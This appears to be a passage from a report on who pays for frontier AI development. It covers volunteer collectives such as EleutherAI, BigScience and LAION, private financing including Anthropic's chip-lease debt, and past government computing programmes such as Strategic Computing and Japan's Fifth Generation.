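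The institute has stayed small, with 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators in November 2026. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) put its annual budget at under $3 million, which would pay for about 40 minutes of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter of 2026. Biderman turned down a venture capitalist who offered to raise $100 million if EleutherAI gave up its charitable status. Companies such as OpenAI and Google have hired its staff away at three or four times their pay. EleutherAI no longer tries to build the largest open models, because others have far more money.

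### BigScience and BLOOM

BigScience got much closer to GPT-3's size because it had a state sponsor from the start. It grew out of talks between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and the organisations behind Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. A grant of computing time let the project begin in 2021. Its model, BLOOM, handles 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

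Training took about three and a half months on 384 Nvidia A100 chips, or 1.08 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that would have cost roughly $2.2 million, which is a small sum for today's companies but very large for a group without a bank account.

More than 1,200 people registered for BigScience. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (*BigScience*, 2022) could trace direct contributions to 365 of them, in 38 countries. Most of the 24 participants who answered a survey had worked unpaid. BigScience never became a legal entity, so it could not hire anyone or pay a licence fee. But this informality let employees of technology companies join without asking several layers of managers for approval.

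The supercomputer's timetable was a constant problem. The volunteers needed to agree on rules for handling data, then choose their sources, then clean the text, but the fixed date for training meant they had to do much of this at once. They made decisions by consensus, and when a deadline approached, Hugging Face often used its own resources to finish the work. Two of its employees managed the programme, one of them full-time. Akiki and colleagues think it "far from certain" that BigScience would have achieved as much without this help.

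They also concede that far fewer people could have trained a multilingual model. Most of the volunteers contributed in other ways. About 30 legal scholars spent a week studying the laws that apply to language models in different countries. At a series of events, volunteers wrote more than 2,000 prompts that turned more than 170 existing datasets into tasks in plain English. BigScience used some of these to train a smaller model, T0, which beat models about ten times its size without this kind of training.

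BigScience ended as an organised project in May 2022, and members moved on to other projects, including BigCode. It never paid its core members a salary, but several of the organisers already had salaries from Hugging Face or universities.

### LAION

Christoph Schuhmann, who taught physics and computer science at a German high school, built LAION's datasets with a small team of volunteers, The Japan Times (2023) reported. Two other co-founders, Jenia Jitsev and Mehdi Cherti, were scientists at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, according to Helmholtz's *Artificial Intelligence for All!* (2023). *LAION Roars*, an article in a deep-learning newsletter, puts the cost of the largest dataset at roughly $10,000.

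Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, explain how they kept the work so cheap:

1. They took web pages from Common Crawl, a free archive, and looked for images with "alt text", the description that software reads aloud to blind users.
2. About 300 small rented computers downloaded the images in batches of 10,000. Each batch took 10 to 15 minutes.
3. OpenAI's CLIP model turned each image and its caption into two lists of numbers. The volunteers measured how closely the lists matched by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match, and discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26.

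The last step removed about 90% of some 50 billion images. At the stated speed, 300 computers would need about four to six months to download that many. Members also ran part of the work on their own machines. No batch depended on any other, so the project lost only a few minutes of work when a computer failed.

Testing the data took much more powerful equipment. The team trained its own versions of CLIP on 128 to 400 A100 chips at Jülich. OpenAI's largest comparable model had correctly classified 75.6% of the images in a standard test. LAION's version reached 72.8% with the same number of training images and 75.2% with almost six times as many. The gap was wider on photographs that people had taken at home for the purpose, where LAION's version scored 65.5% and OpenAI's 69.0%. Volunteers could nearly reproduce a company's result, but they needed more data and a public supercomputer. They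 had also relied on OpenAI's free model to filter the data.

Companies benefited greatly from LAION's work. Stability AI, which helped fund LAION, built the image generator Stable Diffusion on its data, and Google used the data for its own generator, Imagen. Schuhmann and colleagues had recommended LAION-5B only for academic research, but could not enforce that limit once anyone could download the dataset.

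Some artists also objected to LAION's idea of a common resource, because the dataset included their work without their consent. In one lawsuit, a German court sided with LAION, partly because LAION gave the dataset away and was not controlled by a company. *German Court Says LAION Didn't Violate Copyrights* reports that the court considered it irrelevant that some LAION members also had paid jobs at companies.

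More seriously, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in December 2023 that the dataset included links to child sexual abuse images. LAION withdrew it and published a cleaned version in 2024. The discovery supports the argument for inspection, since an outsider found the links by examining the data. But people had been downloading the dataset for well over a year, and LAION could not recall their copies.

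LAION's members knew how much they needed a sponsor. In 2023 they started a petition for a public supercomputer with 100,000 AI chips, according to The Decoder's *LAION urges open AI models with continued rapid innovation*. They wanted governments to fund and run it, following the model of CERN. The Decoder later reported 3,627 signatures.

### Who pays for open collectives now

Open collectives were still active in 2025 and 2026, and some ask the public for small donations. LAION has asked for donations through a crowdfunding page called *Democratize Artificial Intelligence*. Possible Worlds Research, a collective that works on small models, asks supporters for €5 to €100 a month.

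LAION gets most of its support as cloud computing, according to CTPwiki's *LAION*. In November 2026, LAION listed a core team of 21 and had recently released a dataset with at least 10 million hours of video. It was asking for donations of money, computing or storage.

EleutherAI gets grants from AI companies and from foundations such as Open Philanthropy and the Omidyar Network. In June 2025 it released the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text. It has also become a small sponsor, offering other open groups grants, computing and technical help through *Building the Global Research Community*. AI2's $152 million from the US government and Nvidia would fund EleutherAI for more than fifty years.

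### What volunteers did well

Volunteers did best at work that many people could do separately and check afterwards, such as collecting data, writing prompts and testing models. EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness became a standard tool for measuring open models. On one well-known multiple-choice test, the group's members found that grading the full text of a model's answers instead of the letters A to D could raise its score about as much as increasing its size from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters. The discovery required only patience and a modest computer, and it affected how everyone should read published scores.

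Volunteers also quickly found new uses for other people's models. In July 2021, OpenAI released image generators which it believed could draw only a fixed set of subjects. Within six days, Katherine Crowson, a member of EleutherAI, had found a way to steer them with any written description.

In their largest projects, though, the volunteers mostly copied what companies had already done. EleutherAI and BigScience followed GPT-3, and LAION followed CLIP. Copying spared them much trial and error, but it still took time. BigScience's BLOOM matched GPT-3's size two years after OpenAI announced GPT-3.

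Volunteers are poorly suited to large training runs, which require hundreds or thousands of chips at once and someone on duty when they fail. Phang and colleagues compare EleutherAI with the Linux operating system, but companies pay many Linux engineers, and programmers can improve Linux in small pieces. The AI volunteers found a sponsor for every large run, and each sponsor had its own reasons for helping. The volunteers replaced their dependence on OpenAI with dependence on Google, CoreWeave or a government, which is safer only if they have several sponsors to choose from.

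Realizing the benefits of inspection also took extra work. EleutherAI offered partly trained copies of GPT-NeoX-20B to anyone who asked, but received no serious requests. It then built Pythia, a family of smaller models designed for studying how training changes a model. Within a week of the release in December 2022, two papers had cited Pythia and a dozen people had written to EleutherAI about it. Smaller models were enough for this research and much easier to fund.

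By then EleutherAI no longer thought researchers needed it to train large models, because companies and governments were releasing bigger ones. Its members could go back to studying how models work. But many of the models outsiders now study come from companies, which can stop releasing them at any time.

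## Can private finance cover the cost?

Volunteers needed a sponsor for every large training run, and companies also need sponsors, for far larger sums. One argument for a government project is that private sponsors will eventually run out of money.

*Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?* (Parker, Miller and Levaunt, 2025), a paper for RAND, sets out possible futures for large general-purpose models according to who pays for the training. It starts from these models' fast-growing use of electricity and chips. Some people conclude that governments will have to coordinate national and even global resources, because the productivity gains and the advantages of being first are so large. Others think the private sector can raise enough money. The paper aims to help governments and companies work out when each kind of funding makes sense. The answer may change as training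 costs grow, since private money could pay for the next generation of models but fall short for the one after it.

Private money comes from customers, from the sale of shares, from a parent company's cash and from lenders.

### Revenue

Revenue from customers is the best source of funding because it doesn't have to be repaid. Anthropic's revenue was $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It grew by 47% that quarter, after growing by 144% in the one before, according to Nolan. The company's operating loss of $567 million included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, Rijo reports. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

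OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). That was about the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's target. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at 1.7 times OpenAI's, which makes OpenAI's about $10 billion. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion that quarter, so it spent well over two dollars for each dollar it earned.

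OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it forecast at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027. A person familiar with its finances told Fortune that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If most of that is cash, it would last about three years at the 2027 rate.

A popular model may not earn back its development cost. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates OpenAI's income and costs for the four months when GPT-5 was its main model. Customers paid about $6 billion. Running the models cost $4 billion, and salaries, marketing and administration took nearly all of the rest. But OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the release. GPT-5 had little time to recover that sum, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook it within three months.

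Sevilla and colleagues still think AI companies could well become profitable. Research for one model helps with the next, and investors in young technology companies often accept years of losses. Uber, for example, lost $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year. Anthropic's results support this view better than OpenAI's, because Anthropic's revenue now covers nearly all of its operating expenses, including research.

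### The sale of shares

A company never has to repay money it gets by selling shares, but its existing owners receive a smaller part of any future profits. Buyers pay for expected growth, so a company can raise the most when it is growing fast.

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 raised a record $81 billion, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Anthropic may have received less, because it had planned for existing shareholders to sell some of the shares and keep the proceeds. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, so $81 billion would pay for about two. In early December the shares were trading 45% above their listing price, which suggests that Anthropic could sell more shares.

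OpenAI has found investors harder to persuade. Huxiu reports that the company cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised about $11 billion by 6 November. OpenAI also lowered the valuation it sought. It plans to list its shares in 2027, and flat revenue would weaken its case to investors.

### A parent company's cash

Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory can do without outside investors as long as their parent companies have cash to spare. But in the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and Google's parent, Alphabet, together spent $556.9 billion on capital projects, mostly AI data centres, which was more than the $542.9 billion their operations brought in (Ehsan, 2026, *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*). This had not happened before in figures going back to 2011.

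The table shows the companies' own forecasts of capital spending, from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), and their free cash flow, from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (Wang 王, 2026). Free cash flow is the operating cash left after capital spending.

| Company | Capital spending expected in 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
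| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Epoch AI had calculated that the five companies' capital spending was growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by about 23%, so spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. If both trends continued for another year, the companies would need roughly $370 billion from other sources in 2027. Fitzgerald expects slower growth, with the four companies in the table spending about $1 trillion in 2027. At that growth rate, the gap would be nearer $130 billion.

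The companies can fill a gap of that size for a while. They have already cut share buybacks by 83%. Alphabet raised about $12.4 billion by selling shares and borrowed $29 billion. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Meta has more than $82 billion in cash and securities and is creating a new class of shares that it could sell. The rating agency S&P expects these five companies and SpaceX to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029. Until then, even the richest parent companies depend partly on outside investors.

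### Debt

Lenders want interest and repayment on schedule, whether or not AI turns out to be profitable. Microsoft can borrow on its reputation, and in October it sold $25 billion of bonds, its first in US dollars since 2017. Younger companies have to offer lenders more than their reputation.

A common solution is a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists for one transaction and keeps its assets, contracts and debts apart from those of its sponsors. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements, describes how such a vehicle borrows money and builds a data centre, while a technology company takes a minority stake and signs a long lease. Meta, for example, has committed to invest 20% of the $41 billion expected cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029.

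The arrangement protects the parent company if the project fails, but it is less attractive to lenders. The Information points out that a new financing vehicle has no track record and that lenders may not be able to demand repayment from the parent.

### The $34.5 billion chip loan

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces one of these deals from beginning to end. Anthropic needed more than one gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom. It got them without paying the full price up front:

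1. Anthropic agreed to lease the chips for five years.
2. Apollo's funds, Blackstone and several banks promised to lend $34.5 billion to a special purpose vehicle called AI XPV Platform.
3. The vehicle buys racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic. The lenders pay in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt never gets far ahead of the equipment.
4. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and gradually repay the debt.

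The debt has three parts, called tranches, with different risks.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Order of repayment | Does Broadcom back it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | US Treasury yield plus 1 percentage point | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders because they are repaid later and have no promise from Broadcom. On $24 billion, that difference is $660 million a year. Epoch AI treats this amount as the most that Broadcom's backing could be worth to the A2 lenders, since part of the difference reflects their being repaid sooner. The estimate assumes that, without Broadcom, lenders would have supplied another $24 billion at about the B lenders' rate, which nobody has tested.

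If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds of a sale go to the A1 and A2 lenders first. Broadcom then makes up what they are still owed, to a reported maximum of $29 billion, and the B lenders get whatever the sale leaves after A1 and A2. Suppose that Anthropic defaulted while it still owed the full $34.5 billion. Leaving out interest and legal costs, the lenders would receive:

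| Sale price of the racks | A1 and A2 lenders receive | Broadcom's part of that | B lenders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | $30 billion | Nothing | $3 billion |
| $20 billion | $30 billion | $10 billion | Nothing |
| Nothing | $29 billion | $29 billion | Nothing |

Broadcom makes $30 billion of debt fairly safe without lending any money. The A1 and A2 lenders rely mainly on Broadcom, while the B lenders rely on Anthropic and the resale value of the chips.

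### The data-centre loans

The chips also need buildings and electricity. Project companies at five sites have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. A company called Fluidstack will rent the sites and supply the capacity to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google will cover part of the lenders' losses.

TeraWulf, the developer of one of the sites, Lake Mariner, borrowed $3.2 billion through its project companies at 7.75%. Google can either pay missed rent and take over the lease, or make a payment towards the debt. In return for this promise, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares. The promise takes effect for each building only when its lease begins, so the lenders rely on TeraWulf to finish construction. That may be one reason they charge two percentage points more than the A2 lenders do for the chips.

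The two sets of loans come to nearly $50 billion. Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualised revenue when it announced the programme in November 2025, and lenders agreed to much of the money before its revenue took off. Epoch AI therefore concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. (It has commercial relationships with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which it discloses.)

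### Suppliers that finance their own customers

One objection to such deals is that the money returns to the suppliers that helped the customer raise it. Broadcom helps Anthropic borrow because it then sells more chips. Google also profits from the chips, and Anthropic has committed $121.3 billion to Google's cloud service. The suppliers can then report rising sales as evidence of strong demand, although they carry part of the risk that the customer cannot pay.

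The main danger is that several losses could arrive together. If Anthropic failed because demand for AI had collapsed, Broadcom would lose a large customer and owe up to $29 billion. It would also be trying to sell racks of AI chips when few people wanted them. Share prices gave a mild example on 4 December. After the news of OpenAI's flat revenue, Nvidia's shares fell by 8% and those of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, by 12%. (Nvidia's chief executive had also just appeared at a Senate hearing, which may explain some of its fall.)

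Some of the money does come from outside the circle, though. Institutional investors lent the cash, and Anthropic's customers paid it $17 billion in one quarter. The objection is therefore weaker for Anthropic than for a start-up with few customers that depends on its suppliers' help. But lenders took only 13% of the chip debt without Broadcom's promise, so the deal is weak evidence that they would finance Anthropic alone on this scale.

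### Chips that lose value

A lender can still sell a building decades after it opens, but AI chips quickly become less attractive as newer ones come out. Alphabet says its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years. If the real figure is shorter, companies will have to replace their chips sooner and lenders' collateral will be worth less.

Whether the chip loan's lenders are repaid after a default could depend on how fast the racks lose value. Suppose the vehicle repays a fifth of the $34.5 billion each year and Anthropic defaults after two years, when $20.7 billion is left. If the racks lose a sixth of their original price each year, they would be worth $23 billion, and selling them would repay everyone. If they lose a third of their remaining value each year, they would be worth about $15 billion. Assuming the tranches shrink at the same rate, Broadcom would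 then have to pay about $2.7 billion and the B lenders would get nothing.

Companies that rent out chips are more confident. In a sponsored article published by The Information, an executive from CoreWeave said that old Nvidia chips such as the V100 and A100 were still earning good returns. He has an obvious interest in lenders believing this. Old chips may also keep their value only while new ones are scarce, and a fall in demand for AI would end the scarcity just when lenders most needed to sell.

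### Commitments far above revenue

Anthropic's $895.4 billion of spending commitments are more than 13 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, but the payments run until 2045, which makes the total easier to cover. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Anthropic had about twice that available at the end of September, $146.6 billion including a credit line. Arrangements that Anthropic can cancel, or that depend on conditions not yet met, account for $213.8 billion of the commitments.

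Some contracts require Anthropic to pay for capacity even if it does not use it. The $895.4 billion excludes another $150–175 billion that the company expects to pay under arrangements with no fixed amount.

About $447.5 billion of Anthropic's compute payments fall in the years up to 2030, or roughly $105 billion a year. To keep compute at its recent 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $180 billion a year, 2.7 times its third-quarter rate. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would reach that level within nine months. If revenue stalled now, as OpenAI's has, the payments would exceed it by about $37 billion a year.

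In response to such worries, Epoch AI argues that revenue has also been rising and that each successful deal makes the next one easier. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about fivefold between the end of 2025 and May 2026, when it passed $47 billion. As Anthropic makes its lease payments, lenders will be able to judge its record, and more of them may be willing to lend. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same approach to finance more than 20 gigawatts for frontier developers by 2028.

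This is a good argument about the next few deals, but 20 gigawatts would require much more borrowing. At the price of the first loan, the chips would cost up to $690 billion. If suppliers backed the same share of the debt as Broadcom did, they would guarantee about $600 billion, minus what the developers had already repaid. Lenders would have to become much more willing to rely on the AI developers themselves, which will probably happen only if revenue keeps growing quickly. Some lenders already want more protection. The Bank for International Settlements found that the cost of insuring large cloud companies' debt against default had risen, especially for those with lower credit ratings.

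### How to tell that private money has run out

Investors bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares in the same month that OpenAI had difficulty filling its funding round, so OpenAI's difficulty alone does not show that private money has run out. One developer can fail while its customers and chips go to a competitor. Spending can also fall for reasons other than a lack of money. Microsoft cut its spending forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late, and it still had cash left over.

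The clearest sign that private finance cannot cover the cost would be a leading developer failing to borrow or sell shares on terms it could afford, despite having plenty of customers and a supplier's guarantee. It would have to cancel chip orders, and its competitors would be unable to raise the money to buy the chips. This could happen if Broadcom or Google had to pay out on a guarantee and lenders then doubted the next one, or suppliers became unwilling to offer one.

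## How past government programmes turned out

If private money ran out, governments would be the most likely sponsors. They have paid for AI research since the 1950s, and in the 1980s several started large programmes to build more intelligent computers. The results were mostly disappointing, but some of the reasons no longer apply.

### ARPA's grants and why they changed

Early funding for AI was small. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field, and the US Air Force and Navy paid for some of the first programs. In 1962 the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Department of Defense, opened an office for computing research. ARPA then provided most of the country's support for AI until the 1990s, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

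The office had only a few programme managers, most of them researchers who expected to return to universities or companies. They could approve a proposal in weeks or days. They gave most of the money to a few universities, chiefly MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and asked for little in return. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, quote the Carnegie Mellon researcher Allen Newell on ARPA's grants: "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with".

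This system was fast but rather cosy. The office's first director, J. C. R. Licklider, helped a former MIT colleague write a proposal for a large computing project, apparently reviewed it alone, and later returned to MIT to run the project. About a third of the project's $2.3 million annual budget went to AI. Roland and Shiman still found few complaints of favouritism, even among researchers outside the circle, because people thought the results justified the money.

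Congress was less patient. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, it passed the Mansfield Amendment, which allowed the Defense Department to fund only research with a direct military use. Congress soon repealed it, but the department kept its stricter rules. In 1973 a sceptical British report on AI by the mathematician James Lighthill prompted a similar review in the United States. George Heilmeier, who became director in 1975, then demanded measurable goals and deadlines from every project. (By then the agency was called DARPA, because Congress had added "Defense" to its name.)

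The researchers lost more freedom than money, though histories of AI often describe the episode as a funding collapse. Roland and Shiman report that basic research fell from about 60% of the computing office's budget to about 40%, while the office's total budget stagnated. The National Research Council says that AI funding at the three main universities did not fall much.

Speech recognition shows how hard it was to judge such research by a deadline. From 1971 DARPA spent $3 million a year for five years to develop programs that could understand continuous speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. A Carnegie Mellon program called Harpy came closest to the goal and may have exceeded it, but nobody had settled the details of the test in advance. DARPA cancelled the next phase. James and Janet Baker, who had worked on the project as students, continued the research at IBM and then in their own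 company, with some later help from DARPA. They released a successful dictation program in 1997, more than twenty years after the project ended.

### Three programmes of the 1980s

US federal funding for computer science research grew from less than $10 million in 1960 to almost $1 billion in 1995, according to the National Research Council. Most of it supported separate projects. In the 1980s, however, Japan, the United States and Britain each started a national programme whose projects followed a common plan.

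| | Fifth Generation (Japan) | Strategic Computing (US) | Alvey (Britain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1982–1994, including follow-up work | 1983–1993 | 1984–1990 |
| Aim | Parallel computers that reason with logic | Machines that see, understand speech and reason | A stronger computer industry |
| Budget | ¥57 billion (about $320 million) | $1 billion | About £350 million, including £150 million from companies |
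| Who did the work | Mainly staff on loan from companies | Companies and universities under contract | Companies and universities in joint projects |
| Result | Working machines that found no market | Faster computers and some useful software, but no general machine intelligence | More joint research, but no revival of the industry |

### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted a computer that would store facts and rules as logical statements and answer questions by proving new statements from them. Many processors would work on each proof at once. The planners hoped for 100 million to 1 billion logical steps a second, at least a thousand times as many as an ordinary workstation could perform.

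The project produced five working machines and trained a generation of researchers, but the design had two serious weaknesses. The programming languages that ran well on many processors lost much of the logical clarity that had made the idea attractive. Ordinary processors improved so quickly that standard workstations soon outperformed the special machines. MITI was also competing with much larger private budgets. IBM alone spent $1.5 billion on research and development in 1982, nearly five times the project's total cost.

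MITI had already made a similar mistake with software. *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology* (Cusumano, 1989) describes a project from 1976 to 1981 in which 17 companies received ¥7.5 billion to build an automated "software factory". They chose PL/I, a programming language that never became popular for general use, and tools that ran programs in batches just as programmers were switching to interactive terminals. The teams kept to their original plans anyway. An earlier project on image recognition did better. Toshiba and Fujitsu used its results in products such as machines that read addresses for the post office.

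The Fifth Generation project never planned to sell anything and shared its results internationally, so "failure" may be too harsh a word for it. Many American experts had nevertheless presented it as a threat to their country's computer industry. Garvey (2020) argues in *“AI for Social Good” and the First AI Arms Race* that Japan's announcement of the project set off a global AI race that lasted more than a decade. The American and British programmes were both partly responses to the announcement.

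### Strategic Computing

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) promised a new generation of "machine intelligence technology" for military use. DARPA commissioned the main history of the programme, by Roland and Shiman, but withdrew its funding before they had finished and never gave them full access to its records.

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, pictured the programme as a pyramid. Better chips would make faster computers possible, and faster computers would run more capable AI software. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would pay only for specific products, so he added a driverless vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for air force pilots and a battle management system for the navy. About 60% of the money went to industry, and more than 20 of the 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defence companies.

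Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme failed because its parts never connected. The AI software depended on expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. These worked on narrow problems, but DARPA could not turn them into a general tool. The new computers had thousands of processors, but most AI programs ran one step at a time and could not use them.

Frequent changes of leadership made this worse. Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway, who was supposed to reconcile the two men's plans, all left within months of each other in 1985. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme in ten years. Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, thought nobody could direct such a complex technology from Washington, and cut the AI work. By the early 1990s the managers were pursuing computing speed for its own sake.

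Even with better management, the programme would probably not have produced machine intelligence. In May 1991 a computer that Intel had built with the programme's support set a speed record of 8.6 billion calculations a second. At that rate, it would have needed about 3.5 billion years to perform the calculations used to train GPT-6 Astra. The programme's failure is therefore good evidence that research on an unsolved problem is hard to coordinate, but much weaker evidence about whether a government could train a model with today's chips and methods.

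The programme did have some successes. In 1990 the US military used its planning software, DART, to help move an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. DARPA also helped show that computers with many processors could work, and modern AI depends on such machines.

However, rivals complained that DARPA favoured Intel and a start-up called Thinking Machines, which together held most of the market for these computers. In 1993 government auditors confirmed that the agency had made no major purchases of new machines from their competitors. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy the next year. The Cato and R Street writers describe this danger of officials choosing the wrong firm. Kahn and his colleagues also overlooked the personal computer, whose makers eventually spent far more on research and development than the programme's $1 billion.

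### Britain's Alvey Programme

Japan invited Britain to join the Fifth Generation project. British officials, academics and business leaders visited in 1981 and decided that Britain should copy the Japanese approach rather than join the project. John Alvey, a technology director at British Telecom, chaired the committee that designed the resulting British programme. It covered chips, software engineering, expert systems and how people interact with computers.

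The government paid universities' full research costs and about half of companies' costs, which encouraged them to work together. But companies had to find their own money to turn the results into products, and many were ill-equipped to do so. In 1990 Japan's Fujitsu bought control of ICL, the largest British computer maker. Spreading a research budget over many companies and universities could help individual teams, but it could do little about the industry's shortage of customers and capital.

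### Manhattan and Apollo

People who want a government AI project usually compare it with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or Apollo, which put astronauts on the Moon. Both reached their goals within a few years and were far larger than the AI programmes of the 1980s.

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or 0.3% of US GDP over 1943–45. Apollo reached about 0.4% in its most expensive year. Strategic Computing averaged around 0.002%, so the Manhattan Project's share was roughly 150 times as large. The table converts these shares into yearly spending at a US GDP of about $32 trillion and adds two figures for current private spending.

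| Spending | Share of US GDP | Yearly equivalent today |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing, average | 0.002% | $0.6 billion |
| Anthropic's operating expenses, at the rate of the third quarter of 2026 | 0.2% | $70 billion |
| Manhattan Project, 1943–45 | 0.3% | $96 billion |
| Apollo, peak year | 0.4% | $128 billion |
| Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and Alphabet, at the rate of January–September 2026 | 2.3% | $743 billion |

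A new Manhattan Project on this scale could pay for one leading AI company with money left over. But it would cost only about an eighth of what the five technology companies spend on capital projects, some of which are outside the United States or have little to do with frontier AI. At $38 billion per gigawatt, $96 billion would build about two and a half gigawatts of AI data centres a year, with nothing left for salaries or electricity.

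Adjusting only for inflation gives a much smaller figure. The whole Manhattan Project cost about $33 billion in recent prices, less than Anthropic would spend on compute in a year at its third-quarter rate. Share of GDP better measures how much a country gave up for the project, while the inflation-adjusted cost is closer to what the same labour and materials would cost now.

Besides money, the Manhattan Project and Apollo had the advantage that success was easy to judge, by whether a bomb exploded or an astronaut reached the Moon. The National Research Council points out that Apollo was mainly engineering on established science, whereas Strategic Computing needed fundamental discoveries. The Manhattan Project faced more scientific uncertainty than Apollo, but it could afford to try several ways of making bomb fuel at once, while MITI relied mostly on logic programming.

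Both programmes also had a single customer, the US government. No company was selling a cheaper bomb or Moon rocket, so a delay did not make the product obsolete. But the Fifth Generation's machines had to compete with workstations that kept improving.

Frontier AI resembles both cases in some ways. Companies know how to train capable models, and more computing power has usually made them better, so a government would start from a much stronger position than DARPA did in 1983. But there is no agreed definition of when the work is finished, and competitors release new models every few months. Even with an Apollo-sized budget, a government project that took five years to get going could end up like the Fifth Generation.

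### How often the US government has controlled new technologies

Other historical research counts many technologies instead of studying a few famous ones. Bill Anderson-Samways, who helped run the forecasting workshop on government-led AI, compiled a list of important technologies that appeared between 1886 and 2023. It includes technologies with many uses, such as the computer, ambitious goals that scientists deliberately pursued, and inventions with both civilian and military uses. Another researcher used an adjusted version of the list, with 27.5 cases, to estimate how often the US government had been in control.

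"Control" meant being able to make at least half of the important decisions about a technology's development and use just before it first succeeded. The car and the laser scored 0, the first synthetic virus scored 1, and the computer scored 0.33 because several groups developed it. A technology counted as high-cost if its developer spent a share of GDP equal to more than $1 billion today.

| Group | Cases | Under US government control | Share |
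|---|---|---|---|
| All technologies | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| World wars and Cold War | 15.5 | 5.4 | 35% |
| Other years | 12 | 2.3 | 19% |
| High-cost | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Lower-cost | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

The differences could easily be due to chance. If one more or one fewer high-cost case had been under government control, the 38% would have been 50% or 25%. Even if the list were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around the overall 28% would run from about 15% to 47%. The gap between war and peace is about one standard error, too small to be convincing, although governments plausibly take more control in wartime.

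The scores also depend on debatable choices. One reader objected that the human genome scored 0 even though the US government started, largely funded and directed the Human Genome Project. The aeroplane scored 0 because the Wright brothers did not work for the government, despite the military's later influence over aircraft makers. The reader argued that, by this logic, the question is already settled for AI, because researchers invented neural networks with little government involvement. The researcher replied that nobody knows which step in developing AGI will be decisive, so a mixture of early and late stages is reasonable.

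Deciding who counted as government staff was just as difficult. The study included people in the Manhattan Project, but classed the University of Pennsylvania team that built the ENIAC computer for the army as academics. On this basis, contractors completed only 22% of the government-controlled technologies. The forecasters in Anderson-Samways's workshop expected almost the opposite for AI, with consortia and contractors much more likely than a government laboratory to develop it.

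The list is a particularly poor guide to whether a government AI project would work, because it includes only technologies that someone successfully developed. It leaves out failed attempts, such as Strategic Computing's attempt to produce machine intelligence. The figures therefore show how often the US government controlled successful inventions, but not how often its attempts succeeded. A historical average also leaves out the most important fact about AI in 2026, which is that private companies already have the leading models and most of the people who know how to improve them.

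## What governments pay for now

Most governments that spend money on AI support other people's projects. They give grants, build computers for public use, buy AI products, promise to buy products that do not exist yet, acquire shares, and offer cheap land, electricity or loans. What the state gets in return depends on the kind of support, and most of the sums are small by the standards of a frontier company.

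### Research grants

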